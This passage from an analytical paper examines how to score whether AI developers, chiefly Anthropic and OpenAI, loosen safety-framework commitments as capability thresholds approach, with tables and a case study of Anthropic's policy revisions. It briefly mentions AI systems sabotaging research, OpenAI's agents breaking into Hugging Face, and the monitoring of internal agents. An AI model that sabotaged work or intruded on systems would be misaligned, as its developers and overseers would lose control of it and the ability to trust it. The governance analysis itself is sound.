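| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3, chemical and biological weapons | Not ruled out for Claude Opus 4; safeguards applied as a precaution |
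| July 2025 | OpenAI | High, biology | ChatGPT agent treated as High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Alert threshold, chemical and biological weapons | Alert threshold reached by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think; the critical level itself not declared reached |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | High, cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | AI R&D-4, automated AI research | Not crossed by Claude Opus 4.6, but increasingly hard to rule out |
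| August 2026 | OpenAI | Critical, cyber | Not ruled out for Astra |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Critical, cyber | Reached by Astra |

Only the last row records a developer's firm conclusion that a model had reached one of its main thresholds. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI's two High designations were precautions. If a coder counted commitments as binding only after a confirmed crossing, most of the commitments that these declarations triggered would be coded as not binding. The better starting date is when the developer first stopped ruling the threshold out. For Astra, that date was less than four weeks before the confirmed crossing, but the gap may be much longer for other models.

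An alert at Google means only that a model may soon reach a critical level, which fits the part of the definition of a live threshold about what a developer expects of its next models. Google's staff then examine the model more closely, and they may move the alert threshold if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable. An alert therefore supports a score of 2 only until Google publishes a finding that the model is still far from that level.

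Anthropic's statement of February 2026 is harder to classify, because the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold but called the assessments needed to decide this "more subjective than we would like". One coder might accept the conclusion and treat the threshold as not yet binding, while another might reasonably expect the next model to reach it. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy two weeks later, so the coder's choice affects the score of every commitment in that revision that depended on the threshold. A researcher should score those commitments both ways and report whether the result changes.

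A declaration that a model has reached a capability threshold can make only the commitments that depend on it binding. OpenAI's High designation in biology, for example, does not make a promise about cyber safeguards binding. Even when a threshold is binding for deployment, a security commitment may not be if the developer has already done the security work.

### How the scores can go wrong

Developers define their own thresholds and judge when a model reaches them, so a company under pressure could make a binding commitment look slack by delaying a declaration or rewriting the threshold. Thresholds change often; Zhu's corpus contains 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying that the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about. Such a change can be a real improvement, but the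 coder should still apply the old definition to the models of the time, and use outside evaluations where they exist. Conversely, a cautious company may declare that a threshold has been reached before its models are dangerous.

Rising capability creates a different problem, because as models improve, later revisions tend to fall closer to some threshold than earlier ones, whatever the developer's reasons for revising. A study that compared loosenings in 2024 and 2026 would probably find more near live thresholds in 2026, even if developers had chosen which commitments to loosen at random. Comparing commitments within a single revision removes most of this trend. Suppose a developer loosens seven of ten binding commitments (70%) and twenty of fifty slack ones (40%) in the same revision. The growth of AI capabilities between revisions can't explain that difference. It might still have another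 cause, such as closer scrutiny of binding commitments, which would reveal more mistakes in them.

Hindsight can raise scores unfairly. A developer that changed a promise in June may not have known that its July model would reach the threshold, particularly if testing finished late. The coder in the Larkspur case therefore recorded two scores: one based on evidence available on the day of the revision, which better reflects what the developer could have foreseen, and a later one, which better reflects what the change allowed. If the first is 0 and the second is 3, the loosening spared the developer a constraint it may not have expected, which supports the claim less strongly than two high scores would.

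A revision's closeness to the next model release is the easiest evidence to collect and to misread. If a developer releases a frontier model every 120 days, a revision on a randomly chosen day has a 75% chance of falling within the 90 days before a release. If it releases one at least every 90 days, every revision will fall within that window. The timing is informative only if the new model triggered the commitment's requirements and the required measures were not in place.

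Revisions and crossings can also coincide by design. Since March 2025, Anthropic has had a general commitment to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moves up to a new set of required safeguards, so changes to the text should cluster around these moves even if the company is under no pressure. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied that standard. The date alone doesn't show whether the old wording was binding. A coder would also need to know which attackers Anthropic's defences could keep out at the time.

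The window can also miss binding commitments. Roberts and Sufi note that borrowers and lenders may renegotiate to prevent a violation they foresee. A developer that plans ahead could likewise loosen a promise six months before releasing the model that would have tested it. With a 90-day window and no public statement from the company, that change might be scored "unknown" even though the developer made it to avoid being bound.

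## Estimating what a change cost the developer

Slack describes how much an old promise constrains a developer. For a new or stronger promise, the coder estimates added cost, which is the cost of whatever the new text requires beyond the developer's existing practice or its legal duty, whichever is more demanding.

Suppose a company promises four rounds of dangerous-capability tests a year. The law requires two, and the company's staff already run three, so the promise adds one round. A coder who knew about the law but not the practice would count two extra rounds, and a coder who knew about neither would count four. Missing information about the baseline therefore makes promises seem to add more testing than they do, and the least open developers get the most undeserved credit. Loosenings need the same subtraction, because if the company later drops its promise while the law still requires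 two rounds, it can cut at most two.

### What the developer would have done anyway

Political scientists faced this problem when studying treaties. By the mid-1990s, the managerial school had found that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign, and that the threat of punishment has little to do with why. It attributed violations to vague wording, limited capacity and social or economic changes that states could not control. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepted that compliance was high, but argued that most treaties required states to do little more than they would have done without them.

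Their analogy was a school board member who wants to know whether a 75% cut in rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears equally few mistakes, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler, and she couldn't detect that by counting mistakes. States choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their music, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

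Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to measure a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so they suggested using either conditions at the time of signing or a projection of the trend up to then as a rough substitute. By these standards, some well-known agreements were shallow. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%, in line with what both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

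A simple model shows why treaties that demand large changes need enforcement. Two countries that would otherwise charge each other 100% tariffs agree to cut them. The larger the cut, the more the temptation to cheat outgrows the benefit of the deal, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. In the paper's example, two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These numbers don't carry over to safety frameworks, because no treaty partner can retaliate when a developer weakens one. The reasoning still suggests that developers who face no penalty will either promise little or drop demanding promises later.

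A developer that has kept every commitment may likewise have promised only what it was already doing. The two substitutes for the missing alternative, current practice and the past trend, can also disagree. If a company has doubled its security staff every year, a promise to double it again is a large change from current practice but no change from the trend. Neither substitute is much use after a shock. The START treaty cut warheads by 40%, but the Soviet system collapsed, so its earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what it would have built without the treaty. OpenAI's practice before its agents broke into Hugging Face is a similarly poor guide to what the company would have done afterwards without new rules.

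A later dispute over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty showed the argument's limits. States that accept the article agree not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether these states complied because of the commitment or because of the conditions that had led them to sign. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that treaties can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence that willing states sign first does not show that signing has no effect on them. They also criticised the strong assumptions in von Stein's statistical method and argued that selection explained little of the gap between the two sides' estimates.

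Their reply matters for safety frameworks because a developer may adopt a promise in 2024 at no cost, since it already intends to keep it, and find in 2026 that the promise stops it from changing its plans. The coder should therefore score the cost of an addition when the developer adopts it, and score separately whether it binds at each later revision.

### Duties that already apply

Legal duties are easier to date than a company's internal habits. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January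 2026.

Zhu explains that signatories to the Code must maintain a safety and security framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, if they materially change it, to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. While the bill was pending, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* listed other duties, including reporting security incidents within 15 days and protecting whistleblowers.

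In its companion document on these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to review the text at least once every twelve months, report on each covered model, and decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. If OpenAI later copied any of these promises into its Preparedness Framework, doing so would add almost no burden. Similarly, Anthropic promises in its compliance framework to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days, and Zhu points out that this promise follows California's wording almost verbatim.

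Many other promises go beyond the law. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it secures unreleased model weights, but sets no level of security. Promising to publish that description therefore adds no burden beyond the law, whereas promising to keep out foreign intelligence services does. The coder should also take the baseline from the legal texts, because a compliance document records only the company's reading of them. In its compliance document, for instance, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which commits it to little.

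The baseline differs between developers too. SB 53's framework duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole EU Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and Naver was not among the first signatories. Meta must still comply with the AI Act for the models it offers in Europe, but can do so by other means. A measure that appears only in the Code is therefore part of Google's baseline but not Meta's.

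By Zhu's counts, 121 of the 173 added commitments (70%) came in revisions published after SB 53 took effect. The coder therefore has to check most additions against the law, though the timing alone doesn't show that the law required them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework predates both sets of rules, so neither can explain what OpenAI added then.

Legal baselines can also fall. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law and that Anthropic was circulating a draft of one. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress removed a California requirement without replacing it, keeping a framework promise that had only repeated the requirement would become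 an added burden for the developer.

### Six kinds of cost and a scale

After the coder subtracts the baseline, the rest of the change can burden the developer in several ways, some of which leave much better public evidence than others.

| Kind of cost | What the developer gives up | Where outsiders might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Processing power that goes to testing or monitoring, such as OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents, instead of training or customers | Published overhead figures |
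| Delay | Sales and competitive lead while a finished model waits | Dates of testing and release |
| Lost sales | Customers, uses or countries that it turns away | Terms of service, refusal rates, revenue by region |
| Staff and security spending | Money and time for evaluators, audits and access controls | Contracts, job advertisements, company accounts |
| Legal exposure | Protection from fines and lawsuits if it breaks the promise | Laws that make the document enforceable |
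| Lost freedom to decide later | Options that the promise rules out | The wording, and who can change it |

Legal exposure depends on which document contains the promise. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the Act, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose. A new promise in that document carries a risk of penalties that the same promise in the Preparedness Framework may not carry.

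The cost of lost freedom is harder to estimate. Suppose that keeping a promise to pause would cost *C*. The expected cost of making the promise is *p* × *k* × *C*, where *p* is the chance that something triggers the promise while it is in force and *k* is the chance that the developer then keeps it. If a pause would cost $1 billion, *p* is 10% and *k* is 20%, the expected cost is $20 million. An impressive promise can therefore cost a developer little if it is unlikely to be triggered and its text is easy to revise. This links the two halves of the claim, because a company that expects to loosen its commitments once they bind gives up little by adding them.

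But a study of loosening is trying to measure *k*. A coder who assumed that developers break their promises would build the conclusion into the data. The scale proposed below therefore scores every promise as though the developer will keep it, though it does account for whether the trigger is remote.

| Score | Added cost | Observable anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or almost none | A dated record of the same practice before the change, a legal duty already in force, or a trigger that no current or expected model meets |
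| 1 | Small | New reports, meetings or named roles, with no visible effect on products or release dates |
| 2 | Substantial | A paid outside audit, new security controls, a measured compute overhead, a restricted feature, or a delay of less than 30 days |
| 3 | Major | A delay of 30 days or more, a stopped training run, or the loss of a whole market or class of customers |
| Unknown | Cannot be judged | Wording too vague to show what the developer must do |

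A change's overall score is its highest score on any kind of cost. The anchors are mostly effects on products and releases rather than amounts of money, because an audit fee that Google would barely notice could strain a small developer. The 30-day threshold is arbitrary, so a researcher should repeat the analysis with 14 and 90 days. If the coder finds no evidence about earlier practice, they should mark the score as an upper limit.

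### One promise coded twice

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had since begun work and that the company hoped to formalise its voluntary steps over time. Anthropic could, hypothetically, do so by adding one sentence to its Responsible Scaling Policy that promises embedded evaluators this access.

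A coder who had only the old and new versions of the policy would consider the addition demanding, because Anthropic would have to vet the evaluators, give them secure access to confidential systems and spend staff time on their questions. Those new controls would support a score of 2, marked as an upper limit.

A coder who had also read Amodei's essay would know that the evaluators were already at work. If the developer's new sentence promised them no more access than they already had, the coder would lower the score to 0. If it promised more, such as access during training to models they had previously seen only before release, the coder would score only the added access.

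The coder should record Anthropic's September pledge and the later edit as separate events, scoring the pledge up to 2 and the edit 0. Anthropic took on a burden in September, when it had no embedded evaluators. Scoring the sentence at 0 could seem unfair to a company that tries a practice before promising it in writing, but the separate entry for the pledge keeps the September burden in the record without counting it twice. Only the edit belongs in a test of how frameworks change, where it would be a tightening that added little or no burden.

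The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated similar steps across the industry, would not change either score. The accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty that would need to be subtracted.

### When the developer reports its own costs

Developers know their own costs best, but they also have reasons to exaggerate them. An exchange about Anthropic in October 2026 shows how hard their accounts are to use. It began with a backlash against the company's draft federal bill. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic's response to the backlash still did not engage with the heart of the issue. Amodei replied on 21 October in a long post on X (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*).

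In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Calvin's list of nine complaints. Four concerned Anthropic's drive to build faster: its chip team, compute deals worth $500 billion, heavy use of compute to speed up its own research, and the 26% of AI development tasks that Claude now "leads". Two more were that version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and that the separate compliance framework had no binding provisions on internal deployments. The other three concerned a letter to Congress that played down hacking incidents involving Claude, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill.

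Amodei answered with nine decisions from the past year that he called very costly commercially and good for safety:

- supporting SB 53 when regulation was politically unpopular;
- filtering biology questions so strictly that the filters also block legitimate research;
- holding back its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June;
- arguing publicly that government should be able to block model releases;
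- taking a public stance in its February conflict with the US defence department;
- supporting export controls on chips despite the objections of business partners;
- refusing to sell to companies controlled from mainland China;
- publishing long, detailed reports on its models' risks;
- contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

He called Calvin's first four items ordinary business and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He defended the two framework changes as necessary for flexibility. In doing so, he treated losing the freedom to decide later as a real disadvantage, one that Anthropic was willing to accept public criticism to avoid.

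The exchange contains little evidence about revisions for its length. Only two of Calvin's complaints concern the text of a framework, and none of Amodei's nine decisions is a revision. Some of the nine could be evidence of commitments that Anthropic kept to its own disadvantage, but a coder would have to match each one to a promise in force at the time. Both men also chose their own examples. Amodei claims that his list far outweighs Calvin's, but there is no common unit for comparing them.

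Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had cost Anthropic a good deal, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced several of them. If he is right, the added cost of those decisions was lower than it looks, because Anthropic would have acted much the same way without any concern for safety. For example, Amodei wrote that with Mythos, Anthropic waited for stronger cyber safeguards and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If the company also lacked the computing power to serve the general public in February, it would have had to delay part of the release anyway. A coder would also have to exclude interruptions that Anthropic did not choose, such as the one in June, when, according to The Straits Times, Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

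A measure that burdens a developer may also benefit it. Amodei wrote in his November essay that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that such practices sometimes attracted customers too. Export controls might also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. A coder should score the gross burden and list such gains beside it, since a measure can impose a large burden and still leave the developer better off overall.

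Better evidence would come from sources outside Anthropic's control. For Mythos, that could mean dated reports from outside testers and records of the computing capacity Anthropic had in February. For the biology filters, independent researchers could put the same harmless questions to several companies' models and compare how often each refuses. Amodei said rivals sometimes advertise their more permissive models to win customers. Those advertisements would be useful evidence because the rivals had no reason to help his case.

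Anthropic has also filed an S-1, the registration document that American companies submit before selling shares to the public. Its figures deserve more trust than a post on X because securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements in it. But Anthropic's accounts record the revenue it earned, so they are unlikely to show sales it refused. To verify the revenue lost from those sales, a coder would need customer records or contracts that Anthropic had ended. Without them, the coder should mark the cost as claimed and run the analysis both with and without it.

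## Anthropic's loosenings

Anthropic's two largest revisions account for nearly half the loosenings in Zhu's corpus. The table below gives bindingness scores, on the 0-to-3 scale, for the main ones and for several loosenings from revisions that Zhu left out. The scores are a first attempt based on public evidence, and a second coder might well disagree with some.

| Version and date | What Anthropic loosened | Nearest model release | Score |
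|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 Oct 2024 | The promise to pause when safeguards lag | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later | 0 |
| 2.0 | Evaluations every three months | Same | 3 |
| 2.0 | The 6x safety margin in testing | Same | 3 |
| 2.0 | Two protections in the ASL-2 security standard | Same | 1 |
| 2.1, 31 Mar 2025 | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Claude Opus 4, 52 days later | 1 |
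| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Protection of model weights against insiders | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later | 2 |
| 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | Pausing, and security against states, at higher thresholds | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month | 1 |
| 3.0 | The written case on misalignment risk | Same | 0 or 2 |
| 3.0 | The list of capabilities to investigate | Same | 0 |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | The novel-weapons threshold (partly tightened) | Mythos-class models, June | 1 |
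| 3.4, 8 Jul 2026 | The automated-research threshold | Mythos-class models, June | 1 |
| 3.4 | Two rules on Risk Reports | Same | 2 |

### Version 2.0: an alternative to pausing

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's original promise in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

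Version 2.0 gave Anthropic another option if a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, which was to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve measures that were quicker to build, such as blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model for one subject, or moving the weights to an isolated network. These measures had to give the same assurance as the full standard. If none was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the gap was in security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

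Version 2.0 modestly loosened the pause commitment. It let Anthropic keep selling a model that did not meet the full safeguards standard if two executives judged the substitute measures equivalent. Williams and Freund nonetheless treat the commitment as continuous from version 1.0 to version 2.2, and Anthropic said version 2.0 kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The commitment was not yet constraining Anthropic when it was loosened, because no Anthropic model needed ASL-3 safeguards for another seven months.

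The same revision widened an exception that became important later. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0 onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a long entry on the most notable changes in version 2.0 that omits this one.

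Two other changes loosened commitments that were binding. To avoid rushed testing, Anthropic replaced the three-month interval between evaluations, which it had just missed by three days, with six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. It also substituted more general requirements for the 6x margin, which its tests in one area had not been designed to establish, and for a rule that it spend 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities. In both cases Anthropic replaced a requirement it knew it had not fully met, but it disclosed both shortfalls, and neither had delayed a release.

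The old ASL-2 security standard is harder to score. Anthropic dropped its promises to protect against large-scale attacks and against distillation, in which an outsider trains another model on Claude's outputs. It argued that models under ASL-2 were not yet dangerous enough to need these protections. Unlike the pause, these promises applied to every Anthropic model, including the one it released a week later. There is no public evidence that Anthropic was failing to keep them, so they score only 1.

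Version 2.0 also stopped requiring the stricter ASL-3 standard for models that could replicate and adapt without human help. Reaching that threshold now led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3. Only test results could show how near its models were to the threshold at the time, so this change scores "unknown".

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

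Anthropic had promised that by the time it developed a model at one safety level, it would have defined the tests for the next. The promise was due to take effect with the first ASL-3 model. On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic dropped it, 52 days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It said that capability thresholds do not naturally come in levels and that it would instead reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

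The change probably spared Anthropic little work, although the timing looks bad. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold above ASL-3 for weapons development and separated out another for AI research. The policy still required a follow-up assessment to confirm that a new ASL-3 model did not need ASL-4, so Anthropic had to find a way to test for the next level anyway.

The change of 14 May 2025 more plausibly loosened a commitment that was binding. Version 2.2 widened the ASL-3 security standard's exemption for insiders to cover all "sophisticated" insiders. A footnote defined these as anyone, regardless of skill, who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic still promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who had neither, but the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

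Anthropic called this a minor revision and justified it by the threats ASL-3 was meant to address. For chemical and biological weapons, its main worry was that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, the company worried mainly about sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

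Both arguments are reasonable, but neither seems to depend on anything Anthropic could have learned only that month. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), gives some evidence on whether the company's defences would have met the old wording. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the drafting of version 3.0, but the views are his own. He recalls that colleagues disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought it should prevent even technical staff with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have. Others thought it did not need to stop sophisticated insiders, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard.

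His account suggests that the company could not have met the demanding reading of the old text by 22 May. He does not describe what the defences could withstand, so the evidence does not establish a known breach, and the change scores 2. The change is also relevant to the pause promise that Anthropic had softened in October. If the insiders had stayed in scope, Anthropic might have needed the interim measures that version 2.0 introduced.

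### Version 3.0: from promises to recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced most of the previous policy. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It moved many of the old promises to the recommendations, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
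|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training a comparable or stronger model until the required security is in place | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Weight deletion | Delete the weights if neither full nor interim security is possible | No such promise |
| Security against states | Required for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress; expected for advanced weapons capabilities | Recommended to the industry |
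| Automated AI research | A lower threshold at an entry-level researcher's work, and a higher one at dramatic acceleration | One threshold, at two years of progress compressed into one |
| Cyber operations | On a list of capabilities to investigate | Not mentioned as a risk category |

Anthropic must now delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay until it can. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic must then match their protection, and delay until it does.

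Neither condition applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, even though that is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic can't tell what its competitors have, its default is therefore now to carry on, where before it was to keep the safeguards.

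These changes need separate scores. The old text spelled out the training pause and weight deletion only for ASL-3, which Anthropic had adopted nine months earlier, so those passages were not constraining the company. The important promises concern higher thresholds. Before training or deploying a model that reached any threshold, Anthropic had to specify the required safeguards, and for the most advanced research capabilities these had to include protection against theft by states.

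Karnofsky wrote that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing these higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the safeguards in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar. If he is right, the safeguards would have taken longer to build than the time Anthropic was likely to have.

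That is still only a statement by someone who favoured the change. No model had reached those thresholds, and two years is far outside the 90-day window, so the promises score 1. The escape clause also made it somewhat easier to keep the old text, because Anthropic could have invoked the clause and carried on. It would then have had to announce that it was lowering its safeguards and lobby for regulation, which is embarrassing but much less burdensome than a pause.

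The threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work was closer. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had acknowledged that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. The policy would then have required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case explaining how the company had reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only the more distant one, which on timing alone is a striking loosening.

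But Anthropic had just published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that covered much of the same material. A coder who accepts that report as equivalent to the written case would score the commitment 0, while a coder who doesn't would score it 2, because Anthropic could no longer confidently rule the threshold out. The new Risk Reports may contain similar analysis, but Anthropic only has to describe the risk and explain its decision. It no longer has to show that the risk is acceptably low in absolute terms.

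Some of the commitments Anthropic dropped were not constraining it. Its list of capabilities to investigate had only one entry, on cyber operations, for which it had committed to consult experts, run tests before or after release, write up notable results and consider restricting access. By Amodei's account, Anthropic went well beyond this by holding back its Mythos-class models from February while it strengthened their cyber safeguards. The commitment therefore scores 0, and its removal counts against the claim that developers loosen commitments where they bind. The commitment did have some long-term value, because Anthropic had said the assessments were meant to lead to a proper threshold. The company also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy. Williams and Freund found no explanation, but suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to lead to catastrophe.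 There is no sign that the commitments on these weapons were about to constrain Anthropic either.

### Anticipation and candour

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not clearly show whether models had crossed a threshold, so the public case that they were dangerous was weak. The political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company would find the requirements at higher levels very hard to meet. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It chose instead to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

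This comes close to describing anticipatory loosening. Anthropic expected that some promises would become impossible to keep on its own, and changed them before they constrained anything. The company's explanation is better evidence for this than a count of changes, because a revision that loosened 56 of 69 commitments would have loosened most of the binding ones even if it had not targeted them.

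To show how hard the higher levels would be to meet, Anthropic cited a RAND finding that security level 5, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". This only partly supports its explanation, because its new recommendations for advanced weapons and automated research call for security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. The old policy did allow that the most advanced research models might need more than ASL-4 security, so the finding supports Anthropic's point about the most distant requirements. But it doesn't establish how quickly Anthropic could have met the next ones.

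Anthropic also presented the change as honesty about promises it could not keep alone. It argued openly for the main change, though not for most of the smaller ones. This openness is a good reason to trust the company's account of its motives, but the revision still loosened its commitments, and openness does not make the old promises less binding.

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year and regards it mainly as the correction of design flaws. He denies that the company was reacting to an immediate danger or had only just realised that regulation was unlikely. He thinks targets should be ambitious but achievable, like the ASL-3 target for resisting jailbreaks, which led teams across the company to build protections they would not otherwise have built. In his view, the ASL-4 targets were so daunting that staff could either put resources into projects that were unlikely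 to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope for more time.

He also thinks the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a unilateral pause, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But if this pressure ever delayed developers' declarations, bindingness scores that rely on them would be too low.

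Karnofsky doubts that a pause would persuade governments and competitors to act, though it might be worthwhile if it did. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects a similarly long period of uncertainty at higher thresholds, and thinks a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

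He considered keeping the old text and invoking the escape clause when the time came. That would have left staff with two incompatible plans, and he feared rivals would conclude that a company can scrap its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. He also thought the last moment to make the change might come fairly soon. This is a sensible argument for acting early, but it implies that the promise was about to become very burdensome.

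Williams and Freund initially viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible warning, and a report that admits high risk while defending the release will not get the same reaction. They worry less about this than some critics because they already doubted Anthropic would pause. They prefer an openly explained change to a promise Anthropic would not keep or an escape clause that would tempt it to understate its contribution to the risk.

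They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. This is good for safety, and it is also what the claim predicts, since the company kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and gave up stronger ones it had not yet built. The ASL-3 safeguards do still cost money to run and annoy some customers. Williams and Freund suggest several commitments that Anthropic could have added at fairly low cost, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Their biggest concern about other developers is that those developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

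Many readers who replied to Karnofsky's post were less forgiving. Some said that Anthropic's staff had repeatedly described the policy to them as a firm commitment, and that people had made career decisions because of it. They had expected Anthropic to change the policy's safeguards as the science improved, but not to abandon the basic promise to stop. Another objection was that nobody has committed to a pause if they can rewrite the commitment whenever they dislike it. Others thought that Anthropic was treating the lack of political will as fixed, when the company could do a great deal to change it. A few pointed out that Anthropic's leaders have a financial interest in continuing.

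Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he argues that the policy always allowed for revision if competitors did not follow similar rules. That is a fair description of the October 2024 text but a much less accurate one of the original 2023 version. The original made an exception only for an extreme emergency, so people who relied on it had good reason to think that the promise would hold in an ordinary race between developers.

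Both sides' arguments are compatible with the claim, because a commitment can be badly designed and also binding, and a company can have good reasons for escaping it. Karnofsky's account makes it hard to believe that Anthropic changed the policy as the thresholds approached by coincidence. The main uncertainty is whether Anthropic would have made the same change if the thresholds had been ten years away. His complaint that the old policy was distorting daily work suggests that Anthropic might have, but the distortions he describes came mostly from the prospect of reaching the thresholds.

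Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the promise. In November 2026, it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). But outsiders no longer had a rule they could use to predict such a delay.

### Rewording the thresholds that remained

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Most of the edits were small, but three of the four revisions changed a threshold that triggers some of its remaining commitments. After version 3.0, the automated-research threshold matters most, because it determines when the conditional duties to delay apply and when a heavily redacted Risk Report needs outside review.

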